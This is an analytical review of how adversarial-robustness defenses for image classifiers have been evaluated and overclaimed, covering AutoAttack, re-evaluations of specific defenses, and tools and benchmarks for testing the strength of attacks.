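Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defenses than attacking them, according to the checklist. By 2020, all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined had code that was public or available on request. Releasing code makes corrections easier, so it should also make them faster. Any effect on how careful authors are was weak at best, because the claims for all thirteen defenses were inflated.

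#### The turn to adversarial training

Average overclaims could also fall without better testing if researchers stopped proposing the defenses that are hardest to test. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes adversarial training as arguably the only reliable defense. Even ordinary PGD overstates the robustness of a typical adversarially trained network by only a few points.

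The average overclaim can fall without any improvement in testing if the mix of proposed defenses changes. In a hypothetical case, the overclaim averages 3 points for adversarially trained models and 30 for all other defenses. The overall average is then 16.5 points if half of all papers propose each kind, but 5.7 if the other defenses shrink to a tenth of papers.

If this explanation is right, large overclaims should persist among the remaining unusual defenses. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) supports this. It examined nine defenses that adapt the model or the image at test time, and the reported robustness was too high for all nine. But the suites also gave researchers reasons to turn to adversarial training. In 2020, AutoAttack showed that many of the alternatives were less robust than reported, and the leaderboard then ranked variants of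 adversarial training at the top.

#### The suites themselves

If AutoAttack itself had an effect, papers from 2020 onwards should report AutoAttack figures, and the early papers that adopted it do. In late 2021, Lorenz and colleagues wrote in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that it dominated most robustness evaluations in recent work, but they gave no count. A smaller gap between reported and AutoAttack figures would prove little, because the gap closes once authors run the suite themselves.

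A stricter test would compare similar defenses from before and after 2020, using the best attack found since. The leaderboard has a few relevant cases. AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the differential-equation block and the MeanSparse networks by about 2 to 7 points, while the claims for several unusual defenses from 2019 and 2020 were too high by 30 points or more. An effective suite would produce this pattern. However, the later defenses were additions to networks that were already robust, which limited how far their claims could be wrong, and their authors chose to submit them.

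Re-evaluations are the most plausible cause of the rise in adaptive testing. AutoAttack probably made it harder to publish a worthless static defense, but the available evidence can't separate this effect from that of the shift toward adversarial training.

### AutoAttack as a required number

By 2026, papers present AutoAttack as routine. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a defense paper from September 2026, calls it the standard tool of the reference benchmark. The paper proposes a defense that differs from the two most familiar kinds, named in its title, so an attack designed specifically for that defense is especially important.

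Researchers outside the field use AutoAttack too. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a model's training data. They ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images and found that several defenses against reconstruction made the models easier to fool with adversarial examples, with an almost perfectly linear relation between the two effects. A fixed test suits this purpose well because they were comparing models and had no defense against adversarial examples to promote. *Beyond Accuracy*, a similar comparison of training methods and architectures, reached nearly the same conclusions with AutoAttack as with its simpler tests.

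Researchers who propose a new defense risk treating the required number as the whole evaluation. Croce and Hein meant AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it covers only part of the 2019 checklist. It omits transfer attacks, BPDA and attacks that use only the predicted class. Evaluators used the first two to show that the differential-equation block and MeanSparse had not improved robustness.

Researchers who work on adversarial training have little reason to test beyond AutoAttack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) tested a faster automatic attack on nearly 50 defenses. Accuracy was lower than under AutoAttack every time, but by only 0.1 points on average. Such results make AutoAttack accuracy look trustworthy in general, although they mostly concern the kinds of model on which AutoAttack already works. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience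 to Gradient Attacks* noted that research on AutoAttack's weaknesses was scarce.

Some papers define robustness in terms of a particular attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines robust accuracy as accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size, then explains that such results depend on the attack's settings and that AutoAttack is more reliable. Under this definition, a weak PGD attack can't overstate robust accuracy, because robust accuracy is defined as the accuracy measured under that attack.

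AutoAttack can mislead in the same way when a defense changes what counts as a successful attack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports this problem with defenses that add dummy classes to a network as decoys. AutoAttack pushes an image towards a decoy because that is the easiest wrong class to reach, but reaching it does not harm the defended system.

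## Defenses that the standard suite overrated or could not test

RobustBench doesn't accept defenses that run an optimization loop while classifying an image, but their inventors can still run AutoAttack themselves and publish the result. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* tests nine defenses of this type. Before classifying an image, each one uses extra computation either to clean the image (purification) or to adjust the network. The evaluators, who included Croce and Hein, wrote that AutoAttack is not designed for such defenses.

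All nine robustness claims were too high. The table covers the eight defenses with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy under attack of the base network, the same classifier without the extra work.

| Defense | Reported | Measured | Base network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
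| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Kang and colleagues (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

Yoon and colleagues' test, PGD with BPDA and averaging over random draws, was weaker than it looked. Their defense was already differentiable, so BPDA only replaced a correct gradient with a rough one. When the evaluators used the true gradient, averaged over 200 draws, ten steps of Auto-PGD halved the reported figure. The resulting 33.7% is still a large gain over an ordinary network with no robustness, although each classification takes 176 times as long.

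Each of the last five defenses in the table starts from an adversarially trained network, and none improved on its base network. Four scored lower. Three of those lost only one or two points on about 1,000 images, which is weak evidence of harm. The evaluators also tried the method of Wu and colleagues on two other base networks, where it made almost no difference. The 5.5-point loss for the method of Hwang and colleagues is more convincing evidence of harm.

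The defense of Alfarra and colleagues could not have helped, because it changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. If an attacker has made the classifier mistake a cat for a dog, the defense raises its confidence in that wrong answer. The predictions stay the same, apart from rare numerical errors, but very high confidence flattens the loss. This stalls PGD and also Square Attack, which relies on the classifier's scores. The evaluators got around this with an attack that uses only the predicted class, a type that AutoAttack doesn't include.

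### SODEF and the unaltered images

Kang and colleagues designed SODEF, the differential-equation block on the RobustBench leaderboard, so that small disturbances inside the network would die out. They ran AutoAttack on the defended network and also tested that network on images produced by attacking the base network. They reported 57.76% accuracy, compared with 53.69% for the base network alone.

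The transfer test had a serious flaw. When AutoAttack can't fool a network on an image, it returns the original. This is harmless in an ordinary evaluation, because the image counts as robust anyway. But the base network withstood AutoAttack on about 539 of the evaluators' 1,000 test images, so SODEF was tested on unaltered copies of those images. As long as SODEF classified unaltered images about as accurately as the base network did, it could hardly score below 53.9%.

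The other images were also weak. AutoAttack doesn't increase the base network's confidence in a wrong answer after finding one, so its images may lie barely across that network's decision boundary, and SODEF may still classify them correctly. The evaluators repeated this transfer test and got 60.9%.

They then ran Auto-PGD by itself with three losses. They kept the image with the highest loss even if the base network still classified it correctly, since an image that nearly fools one network may fool a similar one. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the base network's 53.9%. With an ℓ2 limit, the base network's accuracy was 59.1%, while SODEF's was 66.8% on AutoAttack's images and 58.2% on Auto-PGD's.

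Mao and colleagues made the same mistake in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, the paper with the long list of attacks. Their defense kept 67.79% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 64.64% against 50 steps of PGD. A suite that contains an improved PGD shouldn't be weaker than PGD, so they should have checked what AutoAttack was returning. Wu and colleagues also found PGD stronger than AutoAttack, and the evaluators suspected the same cause.

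SODEF's second problem was that its inventors computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves another differential equation instead of tracing back through each step of the computation. The method saves memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed the gradient directly and reran AutoAttack, which left SODEF with 49.28% robust accuracy. So the suite's attacks could expose the overclaim when they used the right gradient.

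### Sabre

Sabre is a defense that filters images before an adversarially trained network classifies them. IEEE S&P, the security conference where DEEPSEC had also appeared, accepted the Sabre paper in 2024. Diallo and Patras, who invented the defense, claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. They tested it against FGSM, two versions of PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack.

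Diallo and Patras described their Sabre defense as fully differentiable, but their evaluation code wrapped its filter in BPDA, which replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) removed the wrapper by changing one line of that code, which reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0%.

Diallo and Patras then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small change:

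- The second version rounded colour values, a step the paper had not mentioned. A mistake in the rounding function made its slope negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini added BPDA, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
- The third version rounded in a different place, with a gradient of exactly zero. Carlini skipped that line during the attack and restored it for the final test, which left 0% accuracy.
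- The fourth version had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The published Sabre paper already contained impossible results. It reported that Sabre kept about 92.66% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. It also reported that, on a speech dataset, Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one. GPT-4 found both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and pictures of these results.

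The paper also called Sabre robust to adaptive attacks. In their reply to Carlini, Diallo and Patras said they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, which is roughly what AutoAttack does. They considered attacks designed for Sabre outside the paper's scope. They also said that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model, which is odd because the paper used AutoAttack, and its standard suite includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

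### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a generative network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a defense called DiffPure. It first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the incoming image $x$,

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

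where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should drown out the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model should restore the picture without them. Too little noise leaves the adversarial change in place, and too much destroys the content of the image.

Nie and colleagues made a serious effort to test DiffPure adaptively. They used the adjoint method because tracing the gradient back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and they averaged over 20 random draws. They reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images, about five points better than the best comparable network adversarially trained without extra data.

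Later evaluations gave much lower figures. The classifiers and test images differ somewhat between sources, so the most reliable comparisons are between rows from the same source.

| Source | Test | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with averaging, approximate gradients | 46.84% |
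| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients, one run per image | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The same, majority vote of ten runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The same, correct on all ten runs | 17.19% |

Lee and Kim computed approximate gradients by shortening the denoising process enough to backpropagate through it directly. PGD with the adjoint method left accuracy at 74.38%, and switching only the gradients to their approximation lowered it by more than 27 points. GDMP, a related defense, fell from 75.59% to 24.06% when they replaced BPDA with these gradients, and a purifier called DISCO fell from 47.18% to 0%. BPDA had exposed many overclaims in 2018, but it was the weaker attack against these defenses.

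Lee and Kim recommended PGD with averaging, rather than AutoAttack, for this kind of defense. PGD's advantage came partly from a fault in AutoAttack's code. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that the version for randomized defenses accepts an image as adversarial if it fools the classifier once. Suppose an image fools DiffPure on three runs out of ten. If AutoAttack checks it on one of those three, it stops searching for a better image, but this one will fail in seven out of ten final tests. Checking each candidate 20 times and keeping the most effective one lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as the 55.96% under PGD with averaging.

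Researchers disagree about how much else is wrong with AutoAttack here. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and adds a special loss for the denoising steps. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over all random draws makes the attack ineffective, so they target the vulnerable draws instead. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) blame the way earlier researchers computed gradients and claim that standard attacks work well once this is fixed.

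Kassis and colleagues found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. For example, standard attack code handled random draws one at a time, so researchers averaged over too few of them. A rounding discrepancy in a common software library could also make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. With corrected gradients, Wang and colleagues' method beat ordinary AutoAttack on DiffPure by only three images out of 256 under majority voting, and it did clearly worse on GDMP. These results are good evidence that the gradients mattered more than the choice of attack.

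The lowest figures need more caution. A defense that misclassifies an image on 10% of independent runs has only a 35% chance of classifying it correctly ten times in a row. Requiring ten correct answers makes sense if an attacker can resubmit the same image, but Nie and colleagues hadn't claimed that DiffPure would meet this standard. The difference between 70.64% and 17.19% therefore reflects both an overclaim and a stricter definition of robustness.

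The same problem affects the newest case, MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the process. Its inventors reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attacks. According to Kassis and colleagues, the inventors had failed to compute a meaningful gradient, because the gradient can reach the input only through the guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software leaves out by default.

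With this path restored, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 2.73%, but this counted an image as robust only if all 128 runs classified it correctly. An image that the defense misclassifies on 3% of runs would have about a 2% chance of passing that test. Under majority voting, MimicDiffusion kept 25.78% accuracy, which is a fairer comparison with the original claim and still about 67 points below it.

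### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere in 2024. The defense makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise, and feeds them into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every class. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores and, for each class, takes the third-highest score across the layers, so fooling one or two layers shouldn't be enough to change the prediction.

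The defense seemed promising because attacks on it produced recognizable pictures. An attack aimed at "cat" and starting from a blank image drew cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful. It also did well under AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the released code and confirmed its AutoAttack accuracy, then built a stronger attack from known techniques. These are their CIFAR-10 results on 100 images:

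| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Averaging over random draws added | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Using the better of this attack and an adapted version of Auto-PGD for each image reduced accuracy to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. The figures are imprecise because the sample had only 100 images, but sampling error can't explain a drop of 50 points. Replacing CrossMax during the attack caused the largest single drop. The resulting images still fooled the complete defense, so CrossMax had been preventing attacks from finding adversarial examples that existed.

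The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured the limit of 8 from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the bug. An attack that obeys the threat model can overestimate a defense's robustness but not underestimate it. Because this one exceeded the limit, it could make the defense look weaker than it was. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images and checked them against the original defense with a separate program.

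### Which failures count against the suite

Researchers misused AutoAttack in several of these cases. The transfer tests of SODEF and of Mao and colleagues used its output, which is unsuited to such tests, and Sabre's code gave it a bad gradient. AutoAttack's attacks were not at fault, but its developers could have made such mistakes less likely, for example by warning users that it can return unaltered images.

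Other defenses fell outside RobustBench's rules for reliable testing. Diffusion purification and Ensemble Everything Everywhere are randomized, and the nine test-time defenses run iterative computations on each image. But the fault that overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about six points is an error in AutoAttack itself, because Croce and Hein supplied a special version of it for randomized defenses.

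AutoAttack was built to test fixed, deterministic networks with non-zero gradients, so its errors on those networks are the most direct evidence against it. It overstated the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All and the MeanSparse networks by 2 to 11 points, and decoy classes can also make its results misleading. SODEF is harder to classify because RobustBench listed it, but the 2022 evaluators treated it as a test-time defense.

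Gradient-based attacks can fail even against an undefended network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied ordinary classifiers trained on images from voting ballots. Some became so confident that their gradients vanished in limited-precision arithmetic, and attacking them required a modified DLR loss. Square Attack doesn't need gradients, so this weakness affects parts of the suite but not necessarily the whole.

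These direct failures are few, and most of the measured errors are much smaller than the 50 points for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. But research on AutoAttack's weaknesses is scarce, so some failures may remain undiscovered.

### Does a fixed test invite defenses fitted to it?

Researchers can run AutoAttack on a defense as often as they like before publishing. They may keep changing the defense until its score improves, without noticing that they have made it better at resisting AutoAttack but no more robust to other attacks.

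The same thing can happen across a whole field even if nobody tunes their defense. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which 5 improve robustness, 10 score well only because AutoAttack fails to find adversarial examples that exist, and 85 score poorly. AutoAttack gives the right result for 90 of the 100, but if conferences accept the 15 with high scores, two thirds of the accepted papers will overclaim.

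The defense by Qian and colleagues fits this worry. Their static network kept 65.40% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack but, by their own report, failed completely under AutoAttack. They then added a purification step and reported 65.07% under tests that included AutoAttack. The 2022 evaluators let the gradient pass through the new step, ran Auto-PGD with two losses and measured 12.6% accuracy. The new step mostly protected the network against the tests as Qian and colleagues had run them, though this doesn't show that they were trying to beat the tests.

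Which kind of defense looks best can also depend on the test. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purification does better under AutoAttack, while adversarial training does better under PGD with averaging. A researcher who favours purification therefore has an incentive to report only AutoAttack. The paper gives both results and notes that evaluators usually take the worst case.

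However, many of the errors look accidental. Sabre's BPDA wrapper and MimicDiffusion's missing derivatives would have weakened almost any gradient-based attack, in a fixed suite or not. Large overclaims were also common before 2020, when inventors chose the attacks used to test their own defenses and had at least as much freedom to get a flattering result.

AutoAttack's developers can reply that they offered it as a minimum test and, as Carlini points out, described it and adaptive attacks as "complementary". Other researchers also corrected many of the inflated claims fairly quickly. Carlini published his first critique of Sabre in the month of the conference, and Lee and Kim re-evaluated DiffPure ten months after it appeared. Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated Ensemble Everything Everywhere in the same year that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed it.

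The speed of these corrections is only partly reassuring, because it is known only for defenses that someone chose to re-test, and the same few people still did much of the work. Even after the first correction for DiffPure, there was a long dispute about which gradients to use and how to define robustness.

A minimum set of attacks also works only if reviewers ask for further attacks when a defense needs them. The reviewers of Sabre accepted the paper even though it included no attack designed for the defense, four years after Croce and Hein had explained AutoAttack's limits. They also missed the paper's impossible results, which they could have refuted without an attack suite.

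## Experiments on detecting weak tests and automating adaptation

Sabre's published results were impossible, but a paper's results usually don't show that its evaluation was weak. Critics have mostly had to break a defense to show that its authors tested it badly, which takes expert work. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to test the attack instead, and others have tried to automate that expert work.

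### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes the binarization test, which checks an attack by running it on a modified classifier that is certain to have an adversarial example. The test gets its name because the modified classifier has only two classes.

1. Make 999 randomly changed copies of the image that stay slightly inside the allowed limit, and one copy exactly at the limit. With a limit of 8, the 999 inner copies change each colour value by at most about 7.6, while the last copy changes every value by 8, up or down.
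2. Run the original and all the copies through the defended network, but stop before its last layer and record the values there.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the inner copies in one class and the copy at the limit in the other. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the defense's own evaluation attack on this two-class network, starting from the original image.

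With $f^*$ for the network's original layers and $g$ for the new last layer, the attack faces

$$h(x) = g(f^*(x)).$$

The copy at the limit stays within the threat model and belongs to a different class from the original, so it is an adversarial example. The original layers remain in place, including any that mask gradients. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

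The test must also be too hard for random guessing, or passing it doesn't show that an attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore moved the decision boundary almost up to the planted image and ran random guessing for comparison. They tested the restricted hidden space defense at several levels of difficulty. The original PGD attack and Auto-PGD, which had both overstated that defense's accuracy, found fewer planted examples as the test got harder. FAB, which had broken the defense almost completely, still found all of them.

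A defense that detects adversarial examples needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector does not flag the planted image. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, only some of which are among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken the defenses in nine of these evaluations, so the test only confirmed what was known. The other two defenses had no published break, so they are better evidence for the test.

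The attack that Sarkar and colleagues used to evaluate their training method found the planted example only 4% of the time. Their code left some normalization layers updating during the attack, so the network changed while PGD ran. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. Yang and colleagues evaluated their detector with an attack that ignored it, which scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

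Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the class the network predicted rather than away from the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because its two-class network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, an evaluation of feature scattering, the test was too easy, and random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images.

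A pass therefore shows only that the attack can find a planted example in a closely related network, and it may still miss adversarial examples in the real one. Failing isn't conclusive either. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test, which suggests that even the corrected accuracies may be too high. Because all thirteen defenses turned out to be weak, the experiment can't be used to estimate how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

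The test also assumes an ordinary linear last layer, so researchers proposing a defense without one would have to design their own version. The test still has a large advantage over an adaptive attack for reviewers, who can ask for a score without knowing how to break the defense.

### Watching an attack run

Pintor and colleagues examined what happens while a gradient-based attack runs. They identified six ways the attack can fail and wrote an automatic indicator for each.

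| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that doesn't fool the classifier | Keep the best image |
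| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | An attack on the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

Pintor and colleagues found a previously unreported flaw, silent success, in the PGD code of CleverHans, Foolbox and two other popular attack libraries. Papernot and colleagues had promoted shared code as a protection against weak implementations, but in this case it spread the same mistake to everyone who used it.

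Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defenses, most of which had evaluations already known to be wrong, and repaired the original attacks. They also ran Auto-PGD, the core of AutoAttack, with the cross-entropy and DLR losses. The table shows the defenses' accuracy on 100 images after the attacks.

| Defense | Original attack | Auto-PGD, better of the two losses | Repaired attack |
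|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| A detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

On four of the seven defenses, Auto-PGD did about as well as the repaired attack without anyone diagnosing the problem. On the other three, which needed BPDA or averaging, Auto-PGD overstated accuracy by 12 to 50 percentage points, though the full AutoAttack suite might have done better on some of them.

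The choice of loss also affected how strong the attack was. On the "Weakness into a Strength" detector, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy but only to 68% with the DLR loss. On deep neural rejection, it reduced accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy and 20% with DLR. The DLR loss fixed the problem of very large logits, but it is weaker on this defense because the network gives nearly equal scores to unfamiliar images, which brings the loss's denominator close to zero.

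Neither an ordinary network nor an adversarially trained one triggered any indicator, as should happen when an evaluation is sound. But all six of the more recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested triggered the last indicator. For five of them, the attack failed on 20% to 50% of images even with no limit on perturbation size. For the sixth, by Stutz and colleagues, it failed on every image, and the model kept 90% accuracy at the usual limit.

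Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too strong for at least one of them. The network trained with extra unlabelled images triggered the indicator on up to four images out of ten, yet later attacks lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.15 points. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search the small allowed region well. The result for the model by Stutz and colleagues is more worrying.

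Pintor and colleagues warn that a different attack may still do better even when no indicator is triggered. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has no bugs. A person must still design a new loss or a better model of the defense to repair the last two failures.

### Stronger attacks under a fixed budget

An attack that runs for longer usually breaks more images, so a fair comparison has to limit computation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* builds this into the choice of attacks. Its method, AutoAE, starts with an empty suite $A$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$ and number of steps $t$ with the highest value of

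$$\frac{Q(A \text{ with } (a,t)\text{ added}) - Q(A)}{t},$$

where $Q$ is the share of images that the suite breaks. Suppose one attack breaks 30 more images in 100 steps and another breaks 40 more in 250. The first gains 0.30 images per step and the second 0.16, so AutoAE picks the first. It then recalculates both gains, counting only the images still unbroken.

The paper proves that the finished suite's success rate is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest rate that any suite built from the same candidate attacks could achieve in the same number of steps. This guarantee holds only for the model and images used to build the suite, so its performance on other models has to be tested.

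AutoAE built one suite for the ℓ∞ limit and one for the ℓ2 limit, using two older adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Each suite could use at most 1,000 steps, compared with 1,900 gradient-based steps and up to 5,000 further queries in AutoAttack. On 45 leading RobustBench models, the suites gave these reductions from AutoAttack's figures:

| Ranking | Models | Median reduction (points) | Largest reduction (points) |
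|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 0.055 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 0 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

The paper emphasizes that 29 of these results beat the best known figure. But on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit, the median reduction is only five or six images out of 10,000. AutoAttack was already nearly as strong on these models, and AutoAE's main advantage is that it needs less computation. The ImageNet reductions are larger, so AutoAttack's near-perfect record on small images may not carry over fully to large ones.

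Another result in the paper is hard to believe. An AutoAE suite built for the top CIFAR-10 model reportedly cut its accuracy to 46.3%, 20 points below the 66.53% measured with the general suite. The tailored suite combined four familiar attacks, two of them similar to parts of AutoAttack. RobustBench still listed the model at 66.56% in April 2026. A bug that let the attack exceed the perturbation limit, like the one Fort found in the first re-evaluation of his defense, could produce such a drop. Anyone could settle this by checking the adversarial images against the original model.

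*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared the attacks themselves, testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks from popular libraries and the inventors' own code. Some attacks query the model several times per step, so comparing them by number of steps would be unfair. AttackBench instead counted every forward and backward pass and stopped each attack when it had used up its budget. It kept the best image found so far, which also removed the silent success problem.

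It scores each attack at all limits together. As the limit grows, accuracy under attack falls from the accuracy on unaltered images, $\rho$, towards zero. A stronger attack gives a curve with a smaller area $S$ beneath it. Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found for each image. If that best attack breaks every image at limit $\varepsilon_0$, the score is

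$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_{\text{best}}}.$$

For example, suppose accuracy on unaltered images is 0.9 and the best attack reduces it to zero at a limit of 10, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9. If the area is 5 for the attack being scored and 4 for the best attack, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4), or 0.8. A score of 1 means that no tested attack found a smaller change for any image, though an attack outside the benchmark still might.

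Very few attacks outperformed the rest, even though papers routinely present new attacks as improvements. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors and inconsistent results between different implementations of the same attack. Readers therefore still can't tell how strong a test was from a name like "PGD" or "Carlini and Wagner's attack", eight years after CleverHans set out to fix this problem.

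### Searching for an adaptive attack

All these comparisons use attacks chosen without knowledge of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no such attack would have been enough for all thirteen defenses they examined, and that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". Yao, Bielik and colleagues challenged that claim in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that published adaptive attacks mostly recombine the same components, and wrote a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches through the combinations. It is separate from the similarly named, faster suite from 2022 mentioned earlier.

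The program first tries to make the defended network easier to attack. It removes, one at a time, each layer whose input and output have the same size. It also tries BPDA at every possible place, either treating the operation as if it did nothing or training a small network to imitate it. It uses Auto-PGD to find which change helps most. The changed network is used only to create adversarial images, which the program then checks on the original.

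The program then chooses the attacks. The candidates range from the old one-step FGSM to Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, with different losses, numbers of steps and restarts, and with or without averaging over random draws. Running every combination on every image would take too long, so the program tries promising combinations on a small sample, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats. After selecting one attack, it looks for another that works on the images still unbroken.

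Yao and colleagues tested 24 defenses. The program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them and was similar or slightly stronger on the other 14. AutoAttack again fell far short of the best available attack on a minority of models. Pintor and colleagues describe the search as much more computationally demanding than AutoAttack.

The program can use only the components that its designers included. Removing a redundant layer would help with the unstable loss in the error-correcting defense, and averaging would help with ME-Net. But against the fourth version of Sabre, Carlini had to reverse the direction of every step. That change is not among the network changes or attack options that Yao and colleagues describe. They concede that they automated only part of the process and that automatic methods could not find truly new attacks.

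### Giving the task to language models

A language model that can read and write code isn't restricted to a fixed list of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could break published defenses on their own. Two of its co-authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier co-written the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

The researchers began with 612,495 papers and used two automatic filters to find 1,652 that might propose defenses. They then manually narrowed these to 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different methods. They got the code from only 46 of these to run. The rest usually failed because the code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. Fewer than a quarter of the defenses with public code could be tested after a few hours' work, which limits how much the wider release of code can help with corrections.

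The 46 papers gave 51 working implementations, because some had more than one. The benchmark adds 24 teaching versions from a Google self-study course, which rewrites published defenses to make them easy to analyse. For each defense, the model receives the code and 1,000 images and must produce altered images within the limit. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on unaltered images.

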